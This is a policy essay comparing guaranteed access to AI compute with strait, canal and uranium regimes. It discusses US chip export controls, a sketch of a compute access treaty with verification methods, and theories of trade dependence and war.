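The third test is when the holder may stop passage, and BIS can stop exports of American chips at any time. In April 2025 it told NVIDIA that the H20, which the company had designed to be legal, now needed a licence for China. NVIDIA took a charge of $4.5 billion for stock and orders it could no longer use. Three months later the government reversed the decision. The November rule took effect on publication, without the usual comment period, and gave 30 days' grace only to certain shipments already on their way. In May, BIS guidance (2026) had told genuine data-centre operators that they need not stop using their chips because of it "until further notice".

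A buyer who disagrees with a decision under the US export controls can appeal to a senior official in the department that made it, whose ruling is final. The 2018 law behind the controls exempts them from the ordinary court review of agency decisions, although companies can still bring constitutional claims. China complained to the World Trade Organization in December 2022, and the United States answered that national security was not for the organisation to judge.

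It is not always clear who in Washington makes the decision, either. BIS (2026) stated that the November rule was "written by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council, not by BIS itself. The week before, the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had criticised the Commerce Department for restricting sales to Megaspeed too late. Trump suggested that the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, might have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China. If so, a licence can depend on the state of trade talks as well as on how the buyer will use the chips.

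Congress may take some of this power. The House has passed a bill to extend export controls to remote access, and a Senate proposal would let Congress review licences for advanced chips going to China, adding another American body that can refuse a sale. Foreign buyers would still have no independent body to appeal to.

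## Where does the comparison between waterways and AI compute hold, and where does it fail?

The comparison with waterways works best for rented computing power and worst for chips that buyers keep. Canals are a better guide than natural straits because canals, like fabs, are built at someone's expense, and their owners owe access only after promising it. No waterway treaty covers users who keep the resource, as chip buyers do, and the rules for uranium are more helpful on that problem.

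### What the user takes away

A strait state gives up nothing permanent by letting a ship through, because the ship leaves and the water is as useful to the next one. A chip, however, stays with its buyer for years, in a building the seller may never see. Free Malaysia Today's *Nvidia's Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang* (2026), a Bloomberg story, reports that two Chinese companies installed NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200, in a Shanghai data centre with links to the former head of Megaspeed. Washington can punish whoever supplied the chips, but it has no practical way to get them back.

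Renting compute is much more like passage through a waterway than buying chips is. The customer sends a job to the data centre, the chips process it, and an hour later they can be running another customer's job. The Cairo Review's *Silicon Borders* points out that nobody can recall a chip once it has reached China, while a provider can shut off online access.

Renting chips to train a model differs from crossing a canal because the company leaves with a model it can copy and use anywhere. Running a finished model on rented chips is closer to a crossing, since the company leaves with answers. The 1888 Suez convention addressed a similar problem by letting warships of a country at war cross the canal but not load troops, munitions or more supplies than they strictly needed. The same principle would treat running a model as passage and training a large one as loading munitions.

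Selling a chip does not end the seller's influence, though. Morrison Foerster explains that the new American control on remote access applies to later holders of the chip, even if they had no part in the original sale. A customer that loses access to newer chips also soon falls behind, since NVIDIA's B200 has more than twice the rated performance of an H100.

### How long the holder's position lasts

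Unlike the Bosporus's location, TSMC's lead in chipmaking may not last. Wood notes that the company is expanding production in Arizona, Japan and Germany, although most advanced work will stay in Taiwan for the foreseeable future. Better algorithms also weaken the position of whoever controls the chokepoint, and *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) warns that they may greatly reduce the compute needed to build dangerous AI. Sastry and colleagues suggest that controls on compute may therefore delay the spread of a capability but not prevent it.

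Canals have a similar weakness, because ships can go around them. Since 2023, many shipowners have accepted an extra 10 to 15 days to go around Africa instead of through Suez. When Egypt closed the canal in 1967, owners ordered tankers that were too big to use it when it reopened. Export controls could have a similarly lasting effect. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that further controls, such as devices built into chips, would give rival countries another reason to develop their own computing industry. China already has plenty of reasons to do so, although Huawei's output is still a small fraction of NVIDIA's.

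A ship that avoids a canal pays for the detour on every voyage, but a country that learns to make leading chips pays most of the cost once and then no longer needs the supplier.

A treaty limit on AI compute would also go out of date faster than one on warships. Turkey still applies a 1936 treaty's 10,000-ton limit to warships from outside the Black Sea. Training GPT-4 took 10,000 times as much computing as training GPT-2, which OpenAI had released four years earlier (Belfield 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*).

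### Warships and training runs

Turkey can enforce the Montreux limits because anyone can see a cruiser and look up its weight. A data centre training a model for drug research looks the same from outside as one training a model for weapons design, and a single model may do both. American licensing rules deal with this mainly by requiring information about the customer. To sell H200s to China, an exporter must give BIS a list of remote users from eight countries, including China, Russia and Iran, but the list doesn't show what they will use the chips for.

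Officials could learn more by examining the computations themselves, but Sastry and colleagues judge that current techniques for doing so are probably too intrusive to use between countries. Some AI chips may also be in military facilities, where few governments would admit foreign inspectors.

Waterway regimes are not good at judging a ship's purpose either. Germany sent naval vessels through the Turkish Straits disguised as merchant ships, and Russia has more recently moved weapons on civilian ferries. Most regimes avoid the question. Transit passage and the Panama treaty let warships through wherever they are going, and Montreux limits them by size and flag. Officials can also measure the size of a computing cluster, so a compute rule could set limits by size as Montreux does.

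The rule that ships may pass whatever their purpose would be much harder to copy for AI compute. A strait state can tolerate foreign warships because they are usually on their way somewhere else. The United States restricts chips because it fears that China will use them against the United States or its allies.

### One coast or many vetoes

Turkey holds both shores of its straits, so it could promise passage at Montreux on its own authority. No government can promise chips that way, because a leading foundry depends on foreign suppliers. In *The Chain of Peace*, Pham and Scholten (2026) list American, South Korean and European design software, Dutch and Japanese lithography machines, and Japanese chemicals among the things it needs from abroad, and argue that the supply chain breaks if any of these is missing.

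That dependence also gives the holders some protection. Whoever occupies the shore controls the strait, as Germany did in Denmark in 1940, but Pham and Scholten argue that China would defeat its own purpose by seizing TSMC, because the most advanced production lines need ASML's machines. They think China would have more reason to invade if TSMC could make leading chips with Taiwanese inputs alone.

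Private companies can also veto access, and they may refuse more than the law requires. After the November rule, NVIDIA reportedly stopped shipping AI servers to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia while it worked out how to comply (TechSpot, *Nvidia reportedly blocks AI server shipments to Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Indonesia*, 2026). The rule requires only licences there. At Hormuz, insurers similarly kept out ships that Iran might have let through. Governments can also use a company's position. *Governing Through the Cloud* (2024) proposes that cloud providers help regulators oversee AI developers, though it says cooperation between the United States and China will be a key challenge.

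### Who goes first

In normal times, one ship's passage through a strait barely limits another's, so the strait state can easily treat ships equally. AI chips are different because every chip sold to one buyer is one that another has to wait for. The American rules cap sales to China and require exporters to show that these sales will not delay American orders or use up foundry capacity needed for similar or better chips, according to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*.

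During the drought of 2023 and 2024, the Panama Canal didn't have room for every ship that wanted to cross. The neutrality treaty lets American and Panamanian warships go first in an emergency, but it has no rule about which commercial ships go first in a shortage, so some of the places went to the highest bidders. A simple promise of equal access to chips would also fail to settle who goes first in a shortage, and the largest cloud companies would probably outbid everyone else.

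Governments also care how many chips they have relative to their rivals. This concern applies to warships but not to grain ships, so the powers at Montreux limited the total tonnage that outside navies could keep in the Black Sea, as well as the size of each ship.

### Why would a holder owe anyone access?

The Strait of Hormuz is a natural waterway that ships used freely long before the law of the sea existed. According to *Sovereignty of States bordering straits and archipelagic States* (2017), the 1982 Convention tried to give other countries passage as close as possible to the freedoms they had before territorial seas widened. User states were asking to keep access they already had, whereas no country has ever had a right to the output of TSMC, which paid for its own fabs. A claim on chips is therefore more like a claim on a canal, which rests on the owner's promise.

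*Silicon Borders* makes a case that holders owe more than they have promised. It argues that AI infrastructure tends towards natural monopoly, meaning that one supplier can serve the market most cheaply, because building it costs a great deal and serving one more user costs very little. The article then draws on three political philosophers:

- From Aaron James it takes the idea that trade should offer fair gains to everyone who takes part. Controls aimed at China can also hold back poorer countries.
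- From Laura Valentini it takes the idea that economic systems can coerce people, and that coercion needs a justification which those people could accept.
- From Charles Beitz it takes the idea that countries that depend on one another should share essential resources fairly.

The monopoly argument applies better to the foundries than to cloud computing, where customers can choose among several large companies. The argument from dependence is stronger, but it mostly supports access to AI services, since a hospital that can use a good model online has little need to own the chips behind it.

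The article also presents the opposing case, that open access would help hostile armies and intelligence services and that a comfortable American lead leaves time to develop AI safely. It counters that controls are easy to evade and push China to build its own technology. It recommends narrower controls and regular checks that they work, rather than unrestricted access, so the holder of the chokepoint would still decide who gets access.

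### A Chinese laboratory rents chips in Malaysia

*Malaysia to put data centres on alert over US-blacklisted firms* (Tan, 2026) cites a New York Times report that Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, ran NVIDIA chips in a Johor data centre for the Chinese company Alibaba. In late November the United States blacklisted Megaspeed and six related companies, including Speedmatrix. Malaysia then told its data centres not to host them, lease them space or provide them with services. Its trade minister had already said that operators should comply with the new American rule (AsiaOne, *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules*, 2026).

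If Malaysia were a strait state and Alibaba's computing job a ship, the rules of transit passage would forbid Malaysia to refuse the job because of Alibaba's nationality. But Malaysia does not control access. Its position is more like Egypt's after 1882, when the Suez Canal ran through Egyptian land but Britain had troops beside it and had exempted itself from any treaty rule that interfered with its actions.

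Malaysia also bears much of the cost. *'Sudden chill amid a boom'* (Mustaffa, 2026) reports that data centres and cloud computing made up 35.2 per cent of the investment Malaysia approved in the first nine months of 2026. One former manager of a Malaysian data-centre project, speaking anonymously in the week after the rule took effect, estimated that up to half of the future capacity already under contract in South-East Asia "may not happen".

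The Montreux limit on outside navies in the Black Sea is the waterway rule that fits best. The remote-access control also caps the compute an operator may supply to companies from embargoed countries without a licence, and BIS counts linked data centres together much as Turkey counts ships together. But BIS can change its threshold whenever it likes, while Turkey cannot lower the Montreux limit alone, and that limit protects every outside navy.

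### A chip shipment to an ally

A Japanese university that orders 1,000 H100s today needs no American licence. But it has no assurance about next year's order, because the exemption is only a regulation that Washington can change. Shipowners face the same uncertainty at a canal whose owner has signed no treaty.

The Panama Canal regime is the most useful model for allies. Applied to chips, its promise of "terms of entire equality" would stop the United States from putting American buyers ahead of Japanese ones. Britain objected to similar favouritism over the canal in 1912. Allies could also cite the canal's rule that tolls must be just and reasonable to object if Washington ever asked them for the 25 per cent it takes on H200s bound for China. However, the canal promise covers all nations, and the United States would presumably extend a chip promise only to friends.

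The waterway model fails once the chips arrive, because the university receiving them could resell them. A canal's owner has no further claim on a ship that has left. In one attempt to control where cargo ended up, Egypt searched neutral ships for goods bound for Israel, but in 1951 the Security Council told it to stop.

The US government has usually handled this risk by judging each buyer. According to The Cairo Review, by 1987 the Reagan administration had been debating for years whether to let India buy a supercomputer. The Pentagon objected because India had a nuclear weapons programme and close ties to the Soviet Union, but the Commerce Department eventually approved the sale of a mid-powered Cray. Two years later, the next administration faced the same question about Brazil and Israel.

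### A supplier stops deliveries in wartime

The waterway treaties are most useful as models for wartime, which they cover in detail. Under the Montreux Convention, Turkey may refuse any warship when it is at war, but it must still let neutral merchant ships through if they are not helping its enemy. A chip supplier under a similar rule could cut off its enemy but would have to keep serving neutral customers.

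The Kiel Canal judgment would matter more to a neutral supplier. If the Netherlands had promised by treaty to sell lithography machines to all members, and two of them went to war, it probably could not stop deliveries just by declaring itself neutral. Germany lost the *Wimbledon* case even though it was neutral and the ship carried munitions. A careful government would want a wartime exception in the treaty before signing.

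How quickly a halt took effect would depend on what the supplier stopped. Traffic through Hormuz collapsed almost at once, but a halt in chip deliveries would leave installed chips running, and a laboratory would feel the loss gradually as its rivals added newer ones. Cutting off a cloud service takes effect immediately.

The Cairo Review compares this power with Starlink, the satellite internet service that Ukraine's army relies on. Starlink's owner, Elon Musk, has said that Ukraine's "entire front line would collapse if I turned it off", and the United States reportedly used that dependence as leverage in negotiations. None of the four waterway regimes has a rule for a private company in that position, and a treaty could bind such a company only through its government.

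### Is uranium a better comparison?

Sastry and colleagues compare training an AI model with enriching uranium. Lightly enriched uranium fuels power stations, and highly enriched uranium can make a bomb. They liken a chip to a centrifuge, the machine that enriches uranium, and a data centre to an enrichment plant. Governments control uranium partly by keeping records of who produces it, where it goes and how people use it, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) sends inspectors to check.

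Renting chips for training also has a counterpart in the nuclear industry, where electricity companies routinely pay foreign plants to enrich uranium for them and take away the product, as a chip renter takes away a trained model.

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, uses the analogy to propose that countries accept an international AI agency's safeguards, including inspection, before they can import advanced chips. Judged by the number of manufacturers, chips would be easier to control than nuclear technology. Each sensitive item on the list kept by the main nuclear exporters has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have one to three. Belfield accepts that the case would weaken if larger training runs stopped producing better models, or if developers learned to train them with fewer chips or across scattered sites.

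Chips give off no radiation, so customs officers cannot detect them as they can uranium, and inspectors cannot check records against a physical signal. A treaty on chips would also be harder to agree on. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises five nuclear-weapon states, including China, and the other members promise not to acquire such weapons. An American-led equivalent for chips would probably put China among the countries that have to accept restrictions, so it would have little reason to sign.

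| Feature of compute | Waterways | Uranium |
|---|---|---|
| Running a model on rented chips | Good match: the user comes and goes | Weak match |
| Training a model on rented chips | Partial match: a warship taking on arms | Good match: paying a foreign plant for enrichment |
| Chips that stay with the buyer | Poor match | Good match: records and inspections |
| Civilian and military use of the same equipment | Partial match: limits by size and flag | Better match, though a model has many more uses |
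| A few dominant suppliers | Good match, but usually only one or two states | Partial match: more manufacturers |
| Favouring one's own companies | Good match: the 1912 dispute over tolls | Weak match |
| Too little for everyone | Good match: Panama's drought | Weak match |

Neither comparison covers the copying of a finished model. Sastry and colleagues note that information about weapon design has often not been enough for a country to build a bomb. Someone who obtains a model's weights, the numbers that store what it learned in training, needs only moderate expertise to run it and far less compute than training required. Controls on chips cannot restrict a model once its weights have left the data centre.

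## What would a treaty on access to AI compute contain?

A treaty on access to AI compute would give people and firms in member countries a right to rent computing power up to a set limit. The countries controlling the supply could not withdraw this right at will. The treaty would deal mainly with rental because a provider can end a rental but a chip cannot be recalled once it is sold. Chip sales would still require a licence, with conditions published in advance. Strait and canal regimes offer a model for each of the main clauses. No existing proposal for an AI treaty contains all of these clauses, because most were designed to prevent dangerous AI and offer access as a reward for compliance.

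### Small users and large ones

Holders could not suspend access for ordinary users, just as strait states may not suspend transit passage. An ordinary user would be anyone renting less than a fixed amount of computing power, because a provider can measure how much a customer rents but cannot reliably judge what it is used for. The clause would also need the Law of the Sea Convention's ban on discrimination "in form or in fact", or a holder could shut out one country's firms with a rule that looked neutral. Finally, it would need a rule for shortages, which the Panama treaty lacks. Members could set aside a fixed share of capacity for outside users, at the price local customers pay.

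Engineers might one day build part of this guarantee into the chips. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees Part III*, a study for the British research agency ARIA, Aarne and Petrie (2025) propose chips that enforce rules agreed between governments. The chips would also have a permanent baseline that always allows small computations, regardless of those rules. Aarne and Petrie compare this baseline to a bill of rights, but think it would be very hard to build into early versions.

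Large users would have to give notice and stay under a limit on compute, much as navies from outside the Black Sea must give notice and stay under tonnage limits under the Montreux Convention. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, outlines how notice could work. A developer would tell its government or an international body before training a highly capable model, and the data-centre operator would check that the developer had done so before supplying the chips.

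Requiring notice is different from requiring permission. In the Corfu Channel case, the International Court of Justice accepted that Albania could regulate passage but not that ships had to ask first. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) is a draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American non-profit that expects superhuman AI to be catastrophic. It would require permission, as Albania did. Developers would have to hand over their training code and data before any run above 10²² operations. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would then have to approve the run in writing, and either could refuse. That suits a treaty for stopping dangerous training, but in a treaty on access it would leave every large user dependent on two governments' goodwill.

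### Three requests from one country

The numbers here are an illustration and come from no existing proposal. Suppose that members run a group of shared data centres under three rules:

- Users from any one outside country may together run at most 160 million TPP at a time, or about 10,100 H100s.
- Anyone who wants more than 12 million TPP, the threshold in the American remote-access rule, must give 15 days' notice.
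- Smaller uses need no notice and do not count towards the ceiling.

Three requests arrive from the same country, which is using nothing else.

| Request | Computing power | Notice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| A university wants 500 H100s to run a translation model | 500 × 15,824 = 7.9 million TPP | None | Passes at once |
| A company wants 4,000 B200s to train a model | 4,000 × 36,000 = 144 million TPP | 20 days | Passes |
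| A ministry wants 2,000 H100s to analyse satellite images | 2,000 × 15,824 = 31.6 million TPP | 20 days | Fails, because the country's total would be 175.6 million |

The ministry could have 1,011 H100s, which would use up the remaining 16 million TPP, or wait for the company to finish. The operator would refuse the rest of the request because it exceeds the limit, without having to decide whether the images are for agricultural or military use.

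A ceiling in TPP limits speed, not the total amount of computing. Chips totaling 160 million TPP, running at a third of peak speed, would perform about 2.6 × 10²⁵ operations in 90 days, somewhat more than OpenAI needed to train GPT-4. Montreux limits how long outside warships can stay in the Black Sea as well as their tonnage, and a 21-day limit on each large use of compute would cut the total to about 6 × 10²⁴. The operator would have to count a run that stops and restarts as one run, so that users couldn't avoid the time limit by pausing.

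Users could also split a large job into small ones. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026), a survey of 20 ways to monitor and control chips, cites a calculation that the developers of BLOOM, a 2022 language model, could in theory have disguised its training as 58 separate runs of 10²² operations. To detect this, data-centre operators would have to compare records and add up each customer's small jobs, which customers would dislike.

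The numbers would also go out of date. Scher and colleagues cite research finding that the computing needed to train a model of a given ability falls threefold each year. At that rate, three years from now 160 million TPP would achieve what 4.3 billion achieves today. A ceiling meant to prevent the training of dangerous models would have to fall by two-thirds a year to remain equally strict. But a country that fears being left behind would want its allowance to rise as its rivals built more data centres, much as the Montreux ceiling could rise as the strongest Black Sea fleet grew. No formula can satisfy both aims, so members would have to choose one.

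The parties would also have to settle who may change the threshold. Scher and colleagues would let the head of a technical body change a limit immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless an executive council, at first only the United States and China, approved it. *Sovereignty, Access, and Extreme Risks* (Stauffacher, 2026), a paper from the ICT4Peace Foundation in Geneva, proposes that the UN's scientific panel on AI review thresholds on a fixed schedule. Either arrangement would restrain the holder of a chokepoint more than the present one, in which the US Bureau of Industry and Security can rewrite its threshold whenever it likes.

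### What holders could charge and refuse

One clause could let governments charge only for services, as in a strait. Data-centre operators would still charge a market price for their chips, electricity and staff. The clause would bar governments from charging for permission, as the United States does when it takes 25 per cent on H200 chips bound for China.

Inspections would need funding, though, and O'Keefe (2024), an American legal scholar, warns in the proposal *Chips for Peace* that arms-control bodies have persistently lacked money. Montreux's fixed, cost-based charge per ton is a workable model, and a small fee per million TPP would fund inspections in the same way. Scher and colleagues would instead collect the money from the countries on the executive council, which would spare poorer members but leave the two most powerful governments in charge of the budget.

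Holders would insist on a security exception, and its wording would determine how much protection the guarantee gave users. Egypt cited the exception in the 1888 Suez convention to justify stopping Israeli ships, and no court ever ruled on that claim. A narrower clause would allow holders to suspend only one named user at a time, on listed grounds such as a false declaration or a refusal of inspection. Each suspension would end after 30 days unless a tribunal extended it.

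Concealed military use is the best reason for a broader exception. An army could rent chips through a university, and the hardware would not reveal it. Aarne and Petrie point out that a chip can hardly detect whether it is controlling a drone, let alone whether the drone is dropping packages or bombs. Members could require armed forces to declare themselves and could expel anyone who lied. The ceiling would also limit how large a model an army could secretly train. It would do much less to stop an army from running a finished model, which takes far less computing. A holder that could not accept this risk should not sign a clause protecting small users.

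### Access in wartime

The wartime clause would follow Montreux, so a holder could cut off its enemy but not civilian users in neutral countries. The holder would also have to give those users time to retrieve their data if the fighting made a data centre unsafe.

The treaty would also need to protect data centres. In June 2026 attackers struck large commercial data centres in the Gulf on the grounds that the computing there supported one side's military operations. According to Stauffacher, banking, payments, transport and logistics then failed in neighbouring countries that had no part in the conflict. The 1888 Suez convention bans fighting in the canal and landing troops there. Similar rules for shared data centres would ban attacks on them and military work in them. A member could hardly ask for protection from attack without accepting the ban on military work, because such work gives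 an enemy a reason to attack. Nothing would enforce either ban, just as nothing enforced the Suez convention when war closed the canal in 1967.

### The operator and the judge

A body separate from any government would run the shared data centres, with its own staff, budget and published rules. The obvious model is the Panama Canal Authority, whose board members serve staggered terms. Separation protects users from everyday political interference better than from a determined government. Egypt blocked Israeli ships from the Suez Canal even while the old Suez company ran it.

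Joint control would be harder to override. The UN Scientific Advisory Board suggests neutral data centres that rival countries would build and guard together. Belfield describes chips that start a large training run only after several governments have cryptographically signed the request. That design gives each of those governments a veto, so a treaty on access would have to reverse it and require several signatures to switch a user off. Aarne and Petrie describe something close to this, with rules that expire unless governments renew them. If negotiations over new rules failed, a majority of governments, or perhaps even one, could extend the old rules and keep the chips running.

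Users and governments could take disputes to binding arbitration, as Egypt offered for canal tolls in 1957. The tribunal would have to work much faster than the courts that heard the waterway cases. The *Wimbledon* judgment came more than two years after Germany turned the ship away, and a laboratory that waited that long to win its case would gain access to chips that its competitors were already replacing. The tribunal should therefore have to rule within weeks, and the user should keep its access until then.

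Washington can currently refuse access to anyone it likes, and no outside judge can overrule it, so it would need a reason to accept a treaty's limits. Holders of waterways accepted limits when they got something in return, such as money for Denmark, wider territorial seas for the strait states and military control for Turkey. The most valuable thing users could offer the United States is information. Washington does not know how many controlled chips reach China, and a treaty could bring it registries, advance notice and inspections in countries where its officials have no right to enter a data centre. The United States already gets some of this by attaching conditions to licences, so the offer may not be enough unless smuggling gets worse or foreign chips get better. A government might also stop honouring the bargain after signing it.

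### Checking what members do

Inspectors would start with a registry. Belfield proposes giving every advanced AI chip a unique identifier and recording each transfer, from the fab to the chip's destruction. Reports from NVIDIA, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta would be enough to begin. If a chip disappeared, its last registered owner would be accountable for it. Random audits would check whether the entries were accurate.

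The registry would also have to include chips sold before it existed. Scher and colleagues argue that the danger comes from the absolute number of unmonitored chips, even if new production soon far exceeds the old stock. They propose searching for old chips through company reports, electricity use, intelligence work and whistleblowers. This would take far longer than registering new chips.

Each chip would also have to show roughly where it is. A trusted server sends the chip a coded challenge and times the reply, which cannot travel faster than light. A chip near a European server can answer within a few milliseconds. For a chip in China, some 7,500 kilometres away, the round trip takes at least 50 milliseconds. (Belfield puts the extra delay at a few microseconds, which is far too short.) Ansari cites an estimate that several dozen servers could do this and would cost less than $1 million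 to set up and maintain over several years. The chip signs its replies with a secret key, and Scher and Thiergart warn that anyone who extracts it could fake the chip's location.

Inspectors would also visit data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none were removed. They could begin at once, without any new technology, though the alleged dummy servers in the Super Micro case suggest that counting is not enough. A government might also report some chips as lost and move them to a secret site, which Aarne and Petrie call the "missing chips problem". They propose chips that need a regularly renewed licence to operate, so that the authorities could let the licences of lost chips lapse. Importing countries object because this power could also let a government cut off honest users.

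It is hardest to prove what a chip has done. Scher and Thiergart describe a method called "compute accounting":

1. The data centre logs every job its chips carry out.
2. An inspector picks some of the jobs and reruns parts of them on computers that both sides trust.
3. If the results match, the hours spent on those jobs count as explained.
4. The data centre shows that the unexplained hours are too few for a forbidden training run.

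For example, 1,000 H100s running for 30 days provide 720,000 chip-hours. If inspectors can account for 95 per cent of them, 36,000 remain, enough for about 4 × 10²² operations at a third of peak speed. That is a tiny fraction of what was needed to train GPT-4, but four times the level at which Scher and colleagues would require approval. Inspectors can therefore use this method to enforce a high limit even if the records have some gaps, but they need almost complete records to enforce a low one. The method also depends on computers that rival governments both trust, which nobody has built yet.

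Chips could eventually keep the records themselves. The H100 already has a protected area that can confirm which code it ran, but Ansari reports that this did not yet work for jobs spread across many chips, which include all large training runs. Aarne and Petrie propose pairing each AI chip with a separate "guarantee processor" inside a tamper-resistant casing. The processor would prove what the chip had done without revealing the model or the data, and could block forbidden jobs.

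Ansari rated how close each method was to use in April 2026.

| Method | What it would show | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Cloud companies' own records | How much computing each customer rented | Works now |
| Visits by inspectors | Whether the declared chips are there | Works now |
| Chip registry | Who is responsible for each chip | Near-term |
| Location checks by software | Roughly where a chip is | Near-term |
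| Tamper-resistant counters on chips | How much computing a chip has done | Needs research |
| Proof of training | How a developer produced a particular model | Needs research |
| Chips that need several governments' approval | That a large run had everyone's consent | Speculative |

A treaty signed today could therefore rely on records, visits and, fairly soon, a registry. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop the on-chip methods and another four years for enough of the new chips to come into use. On that estimate, the methods would be ready between 2032 and 2034 if work began now. Experts consulted by the UN Scientific Advisory Board disagreed more widely about hardware that rival states could trust. The most optimistic thought it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars, and the most pessimistic thought it was impossible.

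Part of that disagreement is about how secure the hardware must be. A government with a specialised laboratory can take a chip apart and defeat its protections, but Ansari argues that it could not afford to do so for thousands of chips. A hidden flaw added at the factory would be more serious because it would affect every chip in the production run. Ansari's standard is that tampering should leave evidence for inspectors to find, as in nuclear inspections. That seems the right test for a treaty whose members can respond to cheating, though it would be too weak if one undetected violation could be disastrous.

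### What existing proposals guarantee

The five main proposals differ most in what a member could count on if relations with the holders turned sour.

| Proposal | Access for members | What could end it |
|---|---|---|
| Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement | Permission to import advanced chips in large numbers | A finding that the country has broken the safety rules, until it complies again |
| Scher and colleagues' draft treaty | Continued use of existing AI; small training runs without approval | An American or Chinese veto on larger runs, or leaving the treaty |
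| O'Keefe's "Chips for Peace" | A choice of cheaper access to AI models, dedicated capacity to run them, training or cash | Expulsion for breaking the rules |
| Aarne and Petrie's chips with built-in rules | Small computations, and possibly models that the sharer cannot take back | For larger computations, expiry of the rules if governments fail to renew them; small ones would continue under the permanent baseline, once engineers can build it in |
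| Stauffacher's three layers | Open models and shared regional computing centres | Lack of money |

Belfield's agreement would allow exports to countries that follow the rules but would not oblige anyone to sell to them. In 2024, Belfield defended it as more generous to China than the export controls then in place, because it would give China a way to regain access. That argument is weaker now that Washington licenses the sale of some H200 chips to China without an inspection treaty.

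The strictest proposal, by Scher and colleagues, would ban training above 10²⁴ operations, although a technical body could make exceptions for safe uses such as medicine and self-driving cars. Groups of more than 16 H100 chips (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be kept in monitored buildings, and countries outside the treaty could not own them at all. Stauffacher would put binding rules only on models above a threshold of 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ training operations, which is at least a hundred times higher. Below it, countries would cooperate voluntarily on technical standards and otherwise make their own laws. The limits differ because Scher and colleagues want to halt progress towards superhuman AI, while Stauffacher wants to supervise a handful of the largest models.

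O'Keefe identifies a problem that affects all five, which is that a country might join, collect chips and models, and then leave with them. Benefits should therefore be robust to defection, meaning that providers can take them back. But that ability weakens the guarantee for members that have done nothing wrong. Dedicated computing capacity in another country meets O'Keefe's condition, while Aarne and Petrie's irrevocable sharing of models gives users a firmer guarantee. The clauses on suspension and arbitration are an attempt at a compromise that lets providers cut a member off but requires an outside ruling for them to continue doing so.

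Open models avoid the problem, since nobody can withdraw a model that a user has already copied. Stauffacher points to Apertus, a Swiss model whose developers published its weights, data and training methods, and argues that adapting such models gives poorer countries most of the benefit at a fraction of the cost. These countries would still need chips to run the models, which may be weaker than those that leading companies keep closed. Stauffacher also warns against relying on promises, because much of the Global South believes that the nuclear powers never properly delivered the peaceful technology they promised in the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Access would therefore have to come early and with funding.

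### A reserve for countries that are cut off

The nuclear industry has one guarantee of fuel supply that does not depend on a supplier's promise. The International Atomic Energy Agency owns a bank of low-enriched uranium at Oskemen, Kazakhstan. It opened the site in 2017 and had filled it by the end of 2019. The bank holds up to 90 tonnes, enough to fuel one large reactor for about three years. Governments and a private American foundation, the Nuclear Threat Initiative, paid the $150 million cost. A member country can buy from the bank if a disruption leaves it unable to get fuel on the market or from another government, provided it accepts the Agency's inspections and has not diverted nuclear material. The bank is meant to remove one reason for countries to build their own enrichment plants, which could also make material for bombs.

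A compute reserve could serve the same purpose by making it less urgent for each country to build its own chip industry. But stockpiling chips would be a poor way to do this. Uranium keeps for decades, while Belfield notes that new chips make older ones outdated within years or even months. At 2025 prices, 10,000 H100s would cost about $310 million, twice as much as the whole fuel bank, and the reserve would have to replace them regularly.

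Members could instead promise a share of the capacity in working data centres. Paying customers would use it in normal times, and a country that lost its supply could claim it within days. This would mainly help hospitals, banks and public services that rent their computing, because a country with its own chips could keep using them for a while after deliveries stopped.

The reserve could also be limited to running models. Scher and Thiergart suggest grouping chips, for example in sets of 128, with fast connections within each group and very slow ones outside it. Such a group can still send answers to users but cannot efficiently work with other groups to train a large model. This would lessen the holders' fear that a hostile army might use the reserve to build something dangerous, although the army could still run models on it.

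A compute reserve would be less independent than the International Atomic Energy Agency's fuel bank. The Agency bought its uranium from suppliers in France and Kazakhstan, so no single government could have stopped it from filling the bank. But almost every advanced AI chip falls under American export rules, wherever its owner keeps it. Unless the United States signed an exemption for the reserve, it could use those rules to deny access to the country that needed the chips.

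## Would guaranteed access to compute calm rivalry or worsen it?

Guaranteed access would calm rivalry if it made users less afraid of being cut off without making them much more dependent. A right to rent modest amounts of compute might do that. Giving China the right to buy the best chips probably would not, because the United States fears what China would do with them and China doubts that American supply would last.

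### When a state expects to lose its trade

Scholars have long disagreed about whether trade prevents war. Liberals argue that trading partners have too much to lose by fighting. Realists answer that a state that depends on others for oil or food has a reason to seize the source. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (1996), the political scientist Dale Copeland proposed trade expectations theory, which holds that a dependent state stays peaceful while it expects trade to continue. If it expects to be cut off, it weighs the risks of war against steady decline, and war can look like the better choice.

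Japan in 1941 is the usual example. It bought about four-fifths of its oil from the United States. That summer Washington froze Japan's assets, which cut off the oil, and Japan had at most two years' supply in reserve. In December it attacked Pearl Harbor and set out to take the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies. The embargo made war more urgent, but it was also a response to aggression, since Japan had been fighting in China for four years and had just occupied southern Indochina.

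The best historical argument against guaranteed access comes from the same year. Under trade agreements signed from 1939, the Soviet Union sent Germany oil, grain and metals, and deliveries continued until Germany invaded in June 1941. Soviet supplies helped to equip the army that attacked. Copeland's defenders can reply that Hitler never trusted the supply to last. That may be true, but in that case no guarantee from Stalin would have helped.

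### Why a promise may not be enough

War harms both sides, so two rivals can usually find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. James Fearon's *Rationalist Explanations for War* (1995) gives one reason they sometimes fight anyway, the commitment problem, in which neither side can trust the other to keep the deal later. Robert Powell's *War as a Commitment Problem* (2006) traces many such failures to large, rapid shifts in power. A state that is about to become much stronger cannot credibly promise not to demand more once it is.

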